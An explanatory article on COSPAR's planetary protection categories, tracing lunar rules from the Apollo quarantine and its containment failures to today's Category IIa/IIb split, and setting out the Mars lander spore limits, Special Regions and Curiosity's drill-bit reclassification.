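# Planetary protection categories and restricted Earth return, compared with biosafety levels and AI safety levels

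## How the five categories work

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping space missions from carrying life, or the chemistry that life depends on, from one world to another. Forward contamination occurs when a spacecraft carries Earth organisms or organic material to another body, such as bacteria to Mars. The organisms could multiply there, or a later mission could mistake the contamination for something native. Back contamination occurs when a returning spacecraft brings harmful extraterrestrial material to the Earth or the Moon.

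Most space agencies work from rules set by the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. COSPAR's *Policy on Planetary Protection* (2026) sorts missions into five categories, I to V, and sets precautions for each. Laboratories that handle pathogens use comparable tiers, and some artificial intelligence developers have created them for their models. The planetary scheme is unusual because part of it guards against organisms that nobody has found.

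COSPAR gives two reasons for the precautions. Missions must not compromise the scientific study of how chemistry led to life and how life evolved, and the Earth must be safe from whatever a spacecraft brings back. *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* explains that organic molecules from Earth could be mistaken for signs of life at the landing site. A life-detection mission that detects its own contamination has failed. COSPAR states on its planetary protection panel's web page that the policy does not protect the Moon or other bodies for their own sake, and does not cover heritage sites, space debris or asteroids on course for the Earth.

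### The treaty and the voluntary standard

The legal basis for planetary protection is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IX obliges states to explore other bodies without causing their "harmful contamination" and to avoid adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether an agency or a company carries them out, and must authorise and continually supervise the company's activities. The treaty has 118 parties according to *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars*, a 2026 paper, and 114 according to COSPAR (2025), a briefing to the US National Academies.

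The treaty does not define "harmful contamination", and COSPAR's policy fills the gap. *Briefing on recent activities by the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 2024) notes that the United Nations' space committee has referred to the policy as a reference standard for Article IX. The policy is still, in COSPAR's words, an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard". COSPAR writes that everyone who flies beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls", although no state has to follow the policy. The guidelines become binding when a government or an agency writes them into its own rules.

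In the United States, for example, *NPR 8715.24*, NASA's procedural rules for robotic missions, makes the agency's safety office responsible for monitoring compliance. The rules bind those outside the agency only through a law or a contract, so a company that flies without NASA's involvement answers to whatever authority its government has set up under Article VI. The rules may be changing. *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (Seasly, Benardini and colleagues, 2025) lists their expiry date as 24 September 2026, and five days after that date *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reported a directive on planetary protection from the head of the agency.

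Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026) write in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* that the voluntary guidelines have global support, as one would expect from members of the panel that drafts the policy. Likavčan (2025), a philosopher who criticises some of the thinking behind planetary protection, also finds in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* that NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and Japan's agency JAXA take the policy as their baseline.

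### From sterilisation to categories

COSPAR was founded in 1958, the year after the first satellite, and its early work in this field concerned sterilising probes. NASA opened a Planetary Quarantine Office in 1963, as Likavčan recounts, and in 1964 COSPAR passed the resolutions to which its policy still refers. The panel now responsible for the policy descends from a Panel on Standards for Space Probe Sterilization and, after that, a Panel on Planetary Quarantine. COSPAR adopted the categories in 1984, through an internal decision circulated by letter that July, and then revised the policy piecemeal. The 2021 version divided the Moon by landing site. The March 2024 version restructured the whole document for the first time since the policy began, according to NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024). It also added Article VI to the preamble, explicitly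 described the policy as voluntary, and replaced "requirements" with "guidelines". In the editorial to that version, COSPAR (2024) explained that a new chapter on reporting was meant to limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator. The current version, approved on 7 November 2025 and published in January 2026, introduced common guidelines for Icy Worlds, nearly round bodies whose outermost layer is mostly water ice by volume.

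### What puts a mission in a category

A mission's category depends on its target body and its type. The first question is whether the target matters to the study of life.

Category I covers all missions to bodies "not of direct interest" for understanding chemical evolution or the origin and evolution of life. COSPAR includes Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io, and asteroids that heat has altered but not separated into a core and outer layers.

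Category II covers all missions to bodies that matter to the study of chemical evolution and the origin of life, but where scientists agree there is only a "remote" chance that contamination would compromise later research. It includes Venus, comets, carbon-rich asteroids, the four giant planets and the Moon, which has its own subcategories for landers.

Categories III and IV cover missions to bodies that are of interest for studying chemical evolution or the origin of life and that have a "significant" chance of contamination. Flybys and orbiters fall in Category III, and probes and landers fall in Category IV. Mars is the standard example, and its landers are divided into three subcategories. Missions to Icy Worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus also start in these categories, and a team that wants Category II has to justify it with an analysis.

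Category V covers every mission that brings samples back to the Earth or the Moon. If scientific consensus holds that the sampled body has no indigenous life, the mission is classed as unrestricted Earth return. All other missions are classed as restricted Earth return, and the team must contain or sterilise what it brings back. For small bodies and Icy Worlds, the classification depends on the answers to six questions.

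The categories depend heavily on the terms "remote" and "significant", which COSPAR defines in footnotes, without numbers. A chance of contamination is remote if the body has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or if they are very unlikely to reach such an environment from the spacecraft. It is significant if the body has a vulnerable environment and there is some likelihood of transfer to it by a plausible mechanism. A moon with a warm ocean under a hundred kilometres of ice can therefore remain in Category II if nothing that lands on the surface could reach the ocean within the relevant period.

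The two definitions can overlap. The footnote on "remote" concerns only the growth of organisms. The footnote on "significant" also covers places where contamination would spoil evidence of chemical evolution, whether or not anything grows there. A frozen crater could meet both definitions, because no microbe would multiply in it but rocket exhaust could contaminate the chemical record in its ice. COSPAR's slides of December 2025 still had a narrower definition of "significant" that mentioned only survival and replication. The policy keeps the Moon's frozen craters in Category II with additional paperwork, which seems sensible, though a mission team could not predict this from the footnotes alone.

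A mission to an Icy World qualifies for Category II only if its team shows that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching surroundings warmer than -28°C within 1,000 years is below one in ten thousand. The policy sets -28°C as the lower limit for the replication of Earth organisms. Where no more specific figure applies, the chance of contaminating a body should be no more than one in a thousand over its period of biological exploration, the time for which scientists want to study it in its native state. That period is 50 years for Mars and 1,000 years for Icy Worlds. COSPAR attributes the difference to how often it expects missions to visit.

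Mission type matters because an orbiter is not meant to touch the ground. It makes no difference to the main category for the Moon or Venus, where every outbound mission is Category II. The route also matters, because COSPAR treats a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft swings past a planet to change its speed, as a flyby of that planet. The Emirates Mission to the Asteroid Belt, for example, will launch in 2028, fly past six asteroids and land on a seventh. Asteroid missions normally belong in Category I or II, but this spacecraft will also swing past Mars, so its team proposed Category III, and COSPAR's panel agreed in writing in April 2025.

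### Two scales under one set of numerals

Categories I to IV protect the scientific study of the target body, while Category V protects the Earth and the Moon, so the five numbers do not form a single scale of danger. Likavčan describes the categories as ranked by the probability of contamination. That is roughly right for the step from II to III, but it does not fit Category V, or Category I, where a body is placed because biologists have no questions about it. Category V covers the Moon so that people and cargo can keep moving between it and the Earth without restrictions, and COSPAR treats the two as a single environment when it considers what may come back.

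A mission that returns samples keeps the category of its outbound journey and also gets a Category V label for the journey home. A Mars sample return is a Category IV mission with restricted return, while a lunar sample return is a Category II mission with unrestricted return. The requirements for the two journeys can differ sharply. COSPAR assigned Japan's Martian Moons eXploration, which is to bring back material from the moon Phobos, Category III for the outbound journey and unrestricted return for the journey home. By Likavčan's count, every sample return mission up to August 2025, from Apollo to the asteroid missions, had fallen in the unrestricted class.

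The two purposes overlap in Mars sample return. If a lander carries Earth microbes to Mars and collects one with its sample, laboratories on Earth may mistake it for Martian life. COSPAR warns that such a false positive could keep the sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict guidelines for every later mission. A sample return mission therefore has to be cleaner at launch than an ordinary Mars lander, partly to avoid false positives when the sample is tested.

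### What each category asks for

Documentation means a planetary protection plan, followed by reports before launch, after launch, after the encounter with the target and at the end of the mission. For Category II, all of these are brief. A cleanroom is an assembly hall with filtered air. COSPAR recommends ISO class 8 or better for all Category III and IV missions. Trajectory biasing means aiming the launch so that spent rocket parts miss the target. For Mars, the chance that any part of the launch vehicle hits the planet within 50 years should be no more than one in ten thousand.

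An organic inventory is a list of the carbon-based materials aboard, generally those with a total mass above one kilogram. A scientist who later finds an odd compound at the site can check the list to see whether a spacecraft left it there. Biological control limits the living organisms a spacecraft carries. A team can calculate the probability of contamination or measure the bioburden, which is the number of living organisms on or in the hardware according to a defined test. For Mars, the test counts hardy bacterial spores. Technicians heat a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, then count what grows on a nutrient gel over 72 hours at 32°C. Engineers reduce the bioburden by baking the hardware or exposing it to hydrogen peroxide vapour. COSPAR's (2024) overview of the panel's work lists European standards for both methods. Containment means sealing in returned material and any hardware that touched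 the target, unless the team sterilises them.

| Category | Documentation | Cleanroom | Trajectory biasing | Organic inventory | Biological control | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| II | Yes, brief | Outer planets and their moons only | Yes | Yes, except lunar orbiters and flybys | No | No |
| III | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IV | Yes, most detailed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, strictest | No |
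| V, unrestricted | As outbound | As outbound | As outbound | As outbound | As outbound | No |
| V, restricted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or sterilisation |

The "unclear" entries come from inconsistencies in the policy itself. One of COSPAR's tables lists documentation and trajectory biasing for Category I missions, while another, in an appendix, lists no requirements for them. The 2024 version stated that COSPAR imposes no guidelines on Category I, but the 2026 version omits that statement. For Category II, a summary table lists an organic inventory only for lunar landers, while the main text extends it to more missions. Both tables are labeled as examples, and COSPAR allows teams to tailor controls to the mission, so these inconsistencies may do little harm. Missions in any category that might accidentally hit Mars must work out how likely that is.

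### A lunar sample against a Mars orbiter

A robotic mission that lands near the Moon's equator, digs up soil and flies it home is Category V. Its outbound leg is Category II, so its team writes the short set of plans and reports. Because it lands, the team also lists the organic residues that its engines and other systems leave behind. The policy sets no bioburden limit and requires no cleanroom. The return leg is unrestricted, and COSPAR states that no technical constraints apply to bringing back lunar material. As far as planetary protection is concerned, the soil can go straight to an ordinary laboratory.

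A spacecraft that will orbit Mars and never land is in Category III, two numerals lower, but its team has far more to do. They must assemble it in a cleanroom, steer the rocket's spent stages away from the planet and write fuller documentation. They must also either show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft hitting Mars is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% from then until year 50, counting failures as well as normal flight, or clean the orbiter to the standard of a basic Mars lander, with no more than 500,000 spores aboard. If the orbiter has to fly low, its orbit may decay within decades, which could lead the team to choose cleaning.

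This extra work costs less than engineers tend to fear, if ESA's figures are typical. COSPAR cites a study by Sinibaldi and Haldemann in which planetary protection made up 1% to 5% of the cost of ESA's Category III and IV missions. ESA has an interest in showing that its compliance is affordable, and the range is little guide to the cost of a restricted sample return, which nobody has yet flown.

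### Who proposes and who reviews

The mission team first proposes a category based on where the spacecraft will go and what it will do there, and supports the proposal with calculations if the category is in doubt. NASA's planetary protection handbook (2024) includes example scenarios for this step. COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection reviews a category on request and, where appropriate, issues one. The mission's engineers decide how to meet the guidelines, and the national or international authority responsible for compliance with the treaty certifies the result.

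The review of Hayabusa2 illustrates what such a proposal contains. This Japanese spacecraft delivered samples of the asteroid Ryugu in December 2020 and then set off for two more asteroids, with a flyby of one planned for July 2026 and arrival at the other for July 2031. The project manager gave the panel the proposed categories and the calculated odds of a collision: about 5 in 10 million for Mars, 1.2% for the Earth and less than 2 in a billion for the Moon. The panel found that the proposal satisfied COSPAR's requirements. Only the Mars figure matters for forward contamination, and it is thousands of times below the limit for an orbiter.

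The panel's exchange about Tianwen-3, China's planned Mars sample return, has been less detailed. According to the panel's briefing, the Chinese side has told it that all measures follow COSPAR's guidelines. COSPAR has no power to check this assurance by inspection. It asks teams to share their plan before launch, report within six months of launch, and report again within a year of the mission's end, but agencies can keep the detailed internal files.

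The panel's make-up reflects this dependence on goodwill. About half its members represent the authorities responsible for treaty compliance, in practice the space agencies, and the other half are independent scientists. The chair and the two vice-chairs may not represent such an authority. Agencies help write the standard that they later apply to their own spacecraft, which probably explains much of its acceptance. It also means that the panel relies mainly on the scientists for independence from the agencies' interests.

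Changes to the policy itself follow a separate process. The panel reviews published research, endorses a new text and sends it to COSPAR's Bureau, which has to validate every amendment. For the 2026 version, the last two steps took a month, from 6 October to 7 November 2025. On 29 September 2026, the panel endorsed a proposed update to the Mars policy (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). Until the Bureau validates it, the Mars guidelines in the 2026 version still apply.

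## The Moon: from quarantine to paperwork

COSPAR now asks lunar lander missions for a few reports and a list of residues, with no extra requirements for the return to Earth. NASA's early rules were stricter. In December 1960 Hugh Dryden, a senior NASA official, signed a memo on sterilising spacecraft bound for the Moon and the planets. In *Evolving, Enabling and Ensuring Safety of Terrestrial, Orbital and Planetary Environments*, Seasly and Benardini (2024) match each stage of lunar policy to its nearest modern category and place the 1960 rules at Category IV, alongside today's Mars landers. In September 1963 NASA replaced the demand for full sterilisation with cleanroom assembly, spore-killing chemicals where appropriate, and protection from recontamination before launch, roughly equivalent to Category III.

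Concern was also growing that returning missions could contaminate the Earth. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that explorers would bring back organisms able to destroy life on Earth (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). In 1963 a subcommittee of the Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, recommended a quarantine programme. NASA relaxed its protection of the Moon that same year.

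### The Apollo quarantine

NASA shared responsibility for the quarantine. In January 1966 the government set up an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. According to the National Academies, its members came from NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and the departments responsible for agriculture, health and the interior. An interagency agreement of July 1969 set out the quarantine provisions. Seasly and Benardini say it addressed two concerns, the catastrophe that alien life might cause in the Earth's biosphere and the scientific value of the samples.

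NASA also needed legal power to hold people, and adopted a regulation, 14 CFR 1211, before Apollo 11 flew. It covered anyone or anything "extraterrestrially exposed", meaning any person, animal or object that had touched another celestial body or entered its atmosphere, and anyone who had been close to such a person or object. The rule therefore applied to a technician who got moon dust on his hand just as it did to the astronauts.

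Apollo's planners assumed that hazardous, replicating microbes existed on the Moon, although they considered this unlikely. NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, a presentation on how the system worked, explains that they based containment on the strictest methods then in use for infectious agents. They isolated the crew for 21 days because most disease agents on Earth produce symptoms within that time. They probably had no other guide, but a slower organism would not have produced symptoms until after the crew's release.

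The quarantine period was counted from the crew's departure from the Moon. After splashdown, the Apollo 11 astronauts put on isolation garments and flew by helicopter to the recovery ship, where they entered a sealed trailer. Fans kept the air pressure inside the trailer lower than outside, so that any leak would draw air in. A physician, William Carpentier, and a technician, John Hirasaki, were isolated with the crew. The trailer was then taken to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, a purpose-built facility of 7,700 square metres, where more medical staff, cooks and stewards joined the quarantine.

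The spacecraft also stayed in quarantine for at least 21 days, and the rocks for 50 to 80 days, depending on the biological tests. Technicians handled the rocks in a vacuum chamber or in gas-tight cabinets with built-in gloves, and they filtered and burned the exhaust air. NASA released some objects early, including the Apollo 11 film, which it sterilised with ethylene oxide gas before releasing it for processing.

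### Where containment failed

*One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023), a history of the programme, describes how NASA assured policymakers and an anxious public that its safeguards were impermeable. The preparations hardly justified this assurance. In December 1968 an inspection team found 140 deficiencies in the laboratory, and during a simulation the following March every laboratory in the building had a containment failure. By April, three months before launch, the back-contamination procedures still lacked approval, according to the Apollo history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

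The largest gap in the quarantine was at splashdown in the Pacific. NASA had studied ways to lift the capsule onto the ship with the crew still inside, but decided that keeping it sealed might suffocate or drown them. Instead, the capsule vented into the atmosphere as it descended, and the crew opened the hatch at sea. The astronauts later found saltwater in their isolation garments, which suggests the garments leaked as well.

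More failures followed in Houston. A photographic technician, Terry Slezak, found moon dust on his hand after picking up a film magazine that Armstrong had dropped on the lunar surface, and he and five colleagues had to join the quarantine. Gloves tore on 28 July, 31 July and 2 August. On 6 August a leaking steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. By then 19 people were in isolation, including the astronauts, and NASA had concealed most of them from the public. A torn glove during the Apollo 12 quarantine sent 11 geologists into containment.

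NASA acknowledges the torn gloves and leaks, calls them infrequent, and maintains that they never compromised the containment of crew or samples. The claim is defensible for some of the laboratory accidents, because staff quarantined the people they knew had been exposed. It does not hold for the recovery, when air from a dusty cabin escaped into the atmosphere.

The plan also contained an exception that could have defeated it. Preserving human life took precedence over the quarantine, so a critically ill astronaut would have gone to the nearest suitable hospital. Few people would have wanted NASA to let an astronaut die in isolation, but Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out before the flight that the exception would release an astronaut whom a lunar organism had made gravely ill.

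### Why NASA stopped

In January 1970, the interagency committee reviewed the first two landings and recommended ending crew quarantine because conditions on the Moon, which had probably lasted for billions of years, made it unnecessary. The Space Science Board agreed in general but saw no reason to end the quarantine yet. Apollo 13 was due to land in the highlands, and the first two crews had sampled only the dark plains. Apollo 13 never reached the lunar surface, and NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, it did so because the Apollo 14 crew was to drill a deep core, which might differ from surface soil.

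The astronauts of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 had no health problems from lunar material. Scientists also exposed plants, animals and microbes to the material or injected them with it, and nearly all showed no ill effects. Some plants grew faster, probably because they could easily absorb nutrients from dust that had never been exposed to water. In one exception, microbiologists reported in March 1970 that bacteria exposed to soil from below the surface had all died within ten hours. No similar harm appeared in the animals or crews, and in April 1971 George Low, NASA's acting administrator, signed the decision to end quarantine.

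Evidence from three landing sites could not prove that the whole Moon was lifeless. The committee's argument from the Moon's long history of hostile conditions mattered at least as much as the healthy mice, and it applied to places no one had visited. The crews' good health did not show whether containment had worked, because there were no lunar organisms to contain.

Apollo 12 also provided a warning about forward contamination. The crew brought back the camera of Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had spent more than two years on the Moon, and laboratory staff found a common bacterium from the human respiratory tract in its housing. Scientists at the time concluded that a technician had breathed on the camera before launch and that the bacterium had survived. It may equally have come from the people who tested the camera in Houston. Either way, this was an early case of the false positive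 that COSPAR's policy now tries to prevent.

NASA still handled lunar rocks carefully on Apollo 15 to 17, but now to protect the samples from contamination on Earth. It revoked 14 CFR 1211 in 1977.

### Up to Category II and partly back

Seasly and Benardini date the Moon's placement in Category I to 1983, a year before COSPAR formally adopted the categories. For two decades, Category I seemed to fit the dry lunar surface.

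Interest in the Moon's poles led COSPAR to reconsider its rules for lunar missions. The Moon's axis barely tilts, so sunlight never reaches the floors of some polar craters, and water that drifts into these permanently shadowed regions can stay frozen for billions of years. In 2004 COSPAR's panel considered whether missions to these regions should have to keep records. In 2008, as NASA prepared the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter and a companion mission that would crash into a polar crater, COSPAR moved the whole Moon to Category II because it was concerned that missions could disturb the frozen deposits.

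The change meant paperwork even for missions that would land far from the ice. The National Academies' *COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (2020), an appendix that reprints the older rules, lists the Moon in Category II "with organic inventory" and does not distinguish between equatorial and polar landers. Seasly (2022), in *NASA's Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation*, shows that at NASA a Category I mission needs no planetary protection documents once the agency's planetary protection officer has agreed to the category, but a Category II mission still needs the officer's agreement to its plans and reports.

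In 2019 NASA convened an independent review board under the planetary scientist Alan Stern to reconsider rules written mainly for government science missions. The board advised that much of the Moon could return to Category I, and that Category II should be kept for places important to the study of life's chemical origins.

NASA acted on this in July 2020 with an interim directive, NID 8715.128, which created two lunar classes. Class I-L covered most of the Moon and removed the forward contamination requirements there. Class II-L kept an inventory requirement for the sensitive polar areas. COSPAR had not yet changed its policy, so for a time a NASA lander bound for the equator could meet NASA's rule but not COSPAR's. The first lesson Seasly and Benardini draw from the period is that international coordination of policy is essential.

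### The argument over the ice

Supporters of lighter rules had a sound biological argument, because Earth microbes have no known place to grow on the Moon. Six Apollo crews had already landed there and left their waste behind, and later crews will bring microbes whatever the rules require. An inventory for a small commercial lander on a dry plain takes staff time and protects little of interest to scientists studying the origin of life. It is also harder to compile than it sounds. Seasly and Benardini report that teams needed to know which volatile substances to list, how accurate the figures had to be and what counted as organic. For Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, NASA had to gather reports from 11 projects.

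The argument for protecting the ice is that its chemistry may record what reached the Moon over the history of the solar system, including the raw materials of life. Nobody can remove the water and carbon compounds that a lander's exhaust adds. Landing far from the ice only partly protects it, because gas on the airless Moon can travel far across the surface before it freezes in a cold crater.

At NASA's request, a National Academies committee published a report in 2020 on lunar volatiles, substances such as water, carbon dioxide and methane that evaporate easily. The committee assessed which regions warranted protection for their scientific value, and how likely a landing elsewhere was to send volatiles to the polar cold traps. COSPAR cites the report for the boundaries it adopted in 2021.

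### Categories II, IIa and IIb

COSPAR (2021) kept the whole Moon in Category II and subdivided the category by what a mission does and where it lands. The 2026 policy keeps these subdivisions, with fuller wording, and also applies them to crewed missions.

| Class | Missions | What the team documents |
|---|---|---|
| II | Orbiters and flybys | The standard brief plan and reports; no organic inventory |
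| IIa | Landings outside the IIb areas | The standard documents, plus volatile organic material, leftover propellant and combustion products |
| IIb | Landings in any permanently shadowed region, south of 79°S or north of 86°N | The standard documents, plus a full organic inventory of materials above 1 kg, including secondary payloads |

The latitude limits come from Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter data. Seasly and Benardini calculate that the southern polar cap covers 348,000 square kilometres and the northern cap 46,200, together 1.04% of the lunar surface. Permanently shadowed craters outside the caps also belong to IIb.

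A recommendation dated 18 May 2021 still called for an organic inventory for orbiters, but the policy that COSPAR approved on 3 June did not. Orbiters eventually come down, however, and some could land in a IIb region. On each circuit, a spacecraft in a polar orbit passes over IIb terrain for 22 degrees of arc at the southern cap and 8 degrees at the northern one, which is 30 of 360 degrees, or 8.33% of its ground track. NASA's guidance therefore calls for an inventory if the chance of landing in a IIb region within 15 years exceeds one in a thousand. Such a landing is extremely unlikely for an orbit tilted less than 70 degrees to the equator.

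The advocates of lighter rules did not get Category I, but across nearly 99% of the surface a lander now lists only its exhaust and residues rather than everything organic aboard. Those who wanted to protect the ice kept the full inventory at the poles and gained a record of exhaust from every landing site, which addresses the concern about drifting gas. However, they got no limits on what a lander may bring or release. A team may land in a shadowed crater and fire its engines over the ice as long as it records what it brought, though the record cannot restore ice that the exhaust has disturbed.

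### Beresheet and undeclared passengers

A system of records works only if the people who fill in the forms know what is aboard a spacecraft. Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019. It carried a small archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American organisation. In August the public learned that the archive also held a few thousand dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. The foundation had not told SpaceIL about the tardigrades, so SpaceIL could not declare them.

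The biological damage was probably negligible, since tardigrades cannot revive or reproduce without liquid water. They also did not break a limit on living organisms, because Category II sets none. The failure was in disclosure, but even if everyone had been candid, COSPAR's inventory would have been a poor way to identify the tardigrades, because the rules at the time asked for organic materials with a total mass above one kilogram, and a few thousand tardigrades weigh less than a gram.

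The 2021 division did not close this gap. Beresheet came down on a northern plain far from the pole, so the same mission would now fall in Category IIa. The inventory for that category covers volatile material and engine products, but not animals sealed in resin. For polar landings, COSPAR now explicitly includes secondary payloads such as the archive, but the one-kilogram threshold still applies. A government that wants to know about a gram of living cargo has to require its disclosure in its own licensing rules.

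## Mars landers: different rules for different places

COSPAR divides Category IV for Mars by what a lander carries and where it goes. A team that lands in a sensitive part of Mars has to clean its spacecraft more thoroughly, whereas on the Moon it would have to write a longer list.

Category IVa covers landers with no instruments for investigating living Martian organisms. Category IVb covers landers with such instruments, and its limits also apply to missions that collect samples for return to Earth. Category IVc covers missions that investigate a Special Region, whether or not they are looking for life. A Special Region is a place on Mars where Earth organisms might replicate or Martian life might exist.

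### The spore limits

| Category | Limits in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| IVa | At most 500,000 spores in total, 300,000 on surfaces, and an average of 300 per square metre |
| IVb | The IVa limits, plus a surface level of 30 spores for the whole lander or for the parts that collect, deliver and analyse samples; the team may instead work to a level set by the sensitivity of its experiment |
| IVc | The IVa limits, plus a surface level of 30 spores for the whole lander if it lands inside a Special Region, or for at least the parts that touch the region if it drives or drills its way in |

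The total of 500,000 spores includes those on surfaces, between parts that fit together, and inside materials such as paint, glue and foam. A lander with the full 300,000 on its surfaces can therefore have 200,000 elsewhere. Few landers would reach 300,000 on their surfaces, because the limit of 300 spores per square metre is stricter for any lander with less than 1,000 square metres of surface. Likavčan notes that NASA's own standard sets the same 500,000 total for landed hardware.

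These figures understate how much life is aboard. Spores are the dormant, tough form that some bacteria take when conditions are bad. Technicians heat a sample and count what then grows on nutrient gel, so the count includes only organisms that tolerate the heat, use oxygen, feed on organic matter and grow at moderate temperatures. It leaves out microbes that prefer the cold or that oxygen kills, though these might be better suited to Mars.

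COSPAR explains that the planners of Viking, the NASA programme that put two landers on Mars in 1976, chose to count spores because they survive harsh conditions and resist sterilising heat. A treatment that kills them has probably killed nearly everything else. The spore count is therefore a sensible check on cleaning, but a poor measure of which microbes are travelling to Mars.

No team could find and count 30 spores on a whole spacecraft, so teams calculate whether they have met the limit of 30. They first show that the hardware meets the IVa limit of 300,000 on surfaces. They then apply a treatment known to cut the number of living organisms by a factor of at least 10,000, which leaves no more than 30. בליזובסקי's *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (2026), an article in Hebrew, reports that technicians preparing NASA's Perseverance rover cleaned the hardware with alcohol and sterile wipes, heated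 suitable parts to between 110°C and 200°C, and used hydrogen peroxide vapour on some components.

### What makes a region special

COSPAR uses two physical limits to decide where Earth organisms could replicate. The temperature must reach at least -28°C and the water activity at least 0.5.

Water activity measures how much of the water in a substance is available to living things. It is the vapour pressure of the water in the substance divided by that of pure water at the same temperature, so it runs from 0 to 1. Pure water has a value of 1, seawater about 0.98 and a saturated solution of table salt about 0.75. The lowest value at which biologists have seen a microbe multiply is about 0.6. COSPAR set both limits with a margin below the lowest values at which any known organism can multiply.

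A place must meet both limits at the same time, which rules out most of the Martian surface. Near the equator, the ground can rise above freezing in the early afternoon, but it is extremely dry then. At night the air comes closer to saturation, but the temperature falls far below -28°C. Salt keeps water liquid in the cold, but it also lowers the water activity. COSPAR notes that some brines on Earth stay liquid below -40°C and are still uninhabitable.

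The other half of the definition, a place where Martian life might exist, is harder to apply because the two limits are based on Earth organisms, and nobody knows what Martian organisms would need.

### One lander in three categories

Suppose a team plans a stationary lander for a dry plain near the equator. It has a camera, a weather station and 200 square metres of surface, including the insides of its compartments. This is a Category IVa mission, so the lander is allowed 300 spores per square metre, or 60,000 across all its surfaces. Ordinary cleanroom assembly, careful wiping and some baking of parts may be enough to meet that limit.

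The scientists then add an instrument to look for living microbes in the soil, which moves the lander into Category IVb even though it is still going to the same plain. The team can bring every surface down to the level of 30 spores, or only the scoop, the chute that delivers the soil and the instrument that tests it. Most teams would prefer the second option, since heat that is harmless to a metal scoop can ruin a battery. They then have to keep the sterilised parts from picking up microbes from the rest of the lander, for example by sealing them under a cover until after landing.

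Now the team removes the instrument and chooses a new site, a slope where salty water might reach the surface. If scientists judge the slope to be a Special Region, the mission is in Category IVc. If the lander comes down on the slope, the team must sterilise all of it. If it lands on the plain and a rover drives to the slope, the team can sterilise only the parts that will touch the region, such as the wheels. The same applies to a drill that reaches a damp layer underground. Landing a few kilometres away can therefore save a lot of work, provided the spacecraft lands on target.

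### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA's Curiosity rover changed category in a less orderly way. Its original rules required NASA to sterilise every part that would touch the Martian surface, including the drill bits and all six wheels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists fear Curiosity rover drill bits could contaminate Mars*. COSPAR asks for the same treatment of a rover that drives into a Special Region. NASA wanted Curiosity to be able to explore water or ice, though it thought the chance of finding any was remote.

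The sterile drill bits were to stay sealed in a box until the rover's arm opened it on Mars. Engineers worried that a rough landing might damage the mechanism and leave the rover unable to load a bit. They therefore opened the box before launch and mounted one bit in the drill, according to Physics Today's *Microbial contamination possibility causes concern about Mars rover* (2012). They also tested all the bits for organic contamination. They worked in a standard cleanroom, according to Science Friday's *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012), but they broke NASA's procedures and had not consulted Catharine Conley, the agency's planetary protection officer.

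Conley learned of the change too late to reverse it. NASA reclassified the mission shortly before its launch on 26 November 2011. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) lists Curiosity in Category IVa, alongside Pathfinder, InSight and the Mars Exploration Rovers. In its new category, the rover could drive and drill on dry ground but could not enter a Special Region. The mission also had to avoid landing where water or ice was known to lie within a metre of the surface.

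In Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, published soon after the launch, Conley said the engineers should have asked before they opened the box, but "in this case it was fine". Scientists had concluded that Gale Crater, the landing site, had no ice at the depths the drill would reach. She also called Curiosity the cleanest robot NASA had sent to Mars since Viking. The following year she said more bluntly that the engineers "shouldn't have done it without telling me."

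The biological risk was probably small, for the reasons Conley gave. The order of events is more troubling, because a category is supposed to determine how engineers treat the hardware, and NASA changed the category to fit hardware they had already handled. The rule still limited the mission somewhat, because the rover could no longer explore the wet or icy places that sterile parts would have allowed it to enter.

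### Should the rules be looser, and where?

The review board that NASA convened in 2019 thought the agency was protecting too much of Mars and advised that much of the planet could move to Category II. It also suggested designating some zones as high priority for the search for life and others for human exploration, where the contamination that crews inevitably bring would be acceptable. Under Category II, the weather station on the dry plain would require paperwork but have no spore limit.

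Setting different rules for different parts of Mars would focus cleaning effort where it matters. But this only works if microbes stay near the lander that brought them or die before they reach somewhere wetter. Wind could carry them away from the landing site. Ultraviolet light from the sun passes through the thin atmosphere and quickly kills exposed microbes, though dust can partly shield spores.

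Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, wanted to loosen the rules in almost the opposite place. They pointed out that no mission had made exploring Special Regions a scientific objective, and largely blamed planetary protection. Meanwhile, agencies and companies were planning to send people to Mars. They argued that once astronauts arrive, human microbes will make native life much harder to identify, so robots should go to the most promising places first, even if the robots are less clean than the rules require. Lyle Whyte, one of the paper's four authors, has since joined COSPAR's panel.

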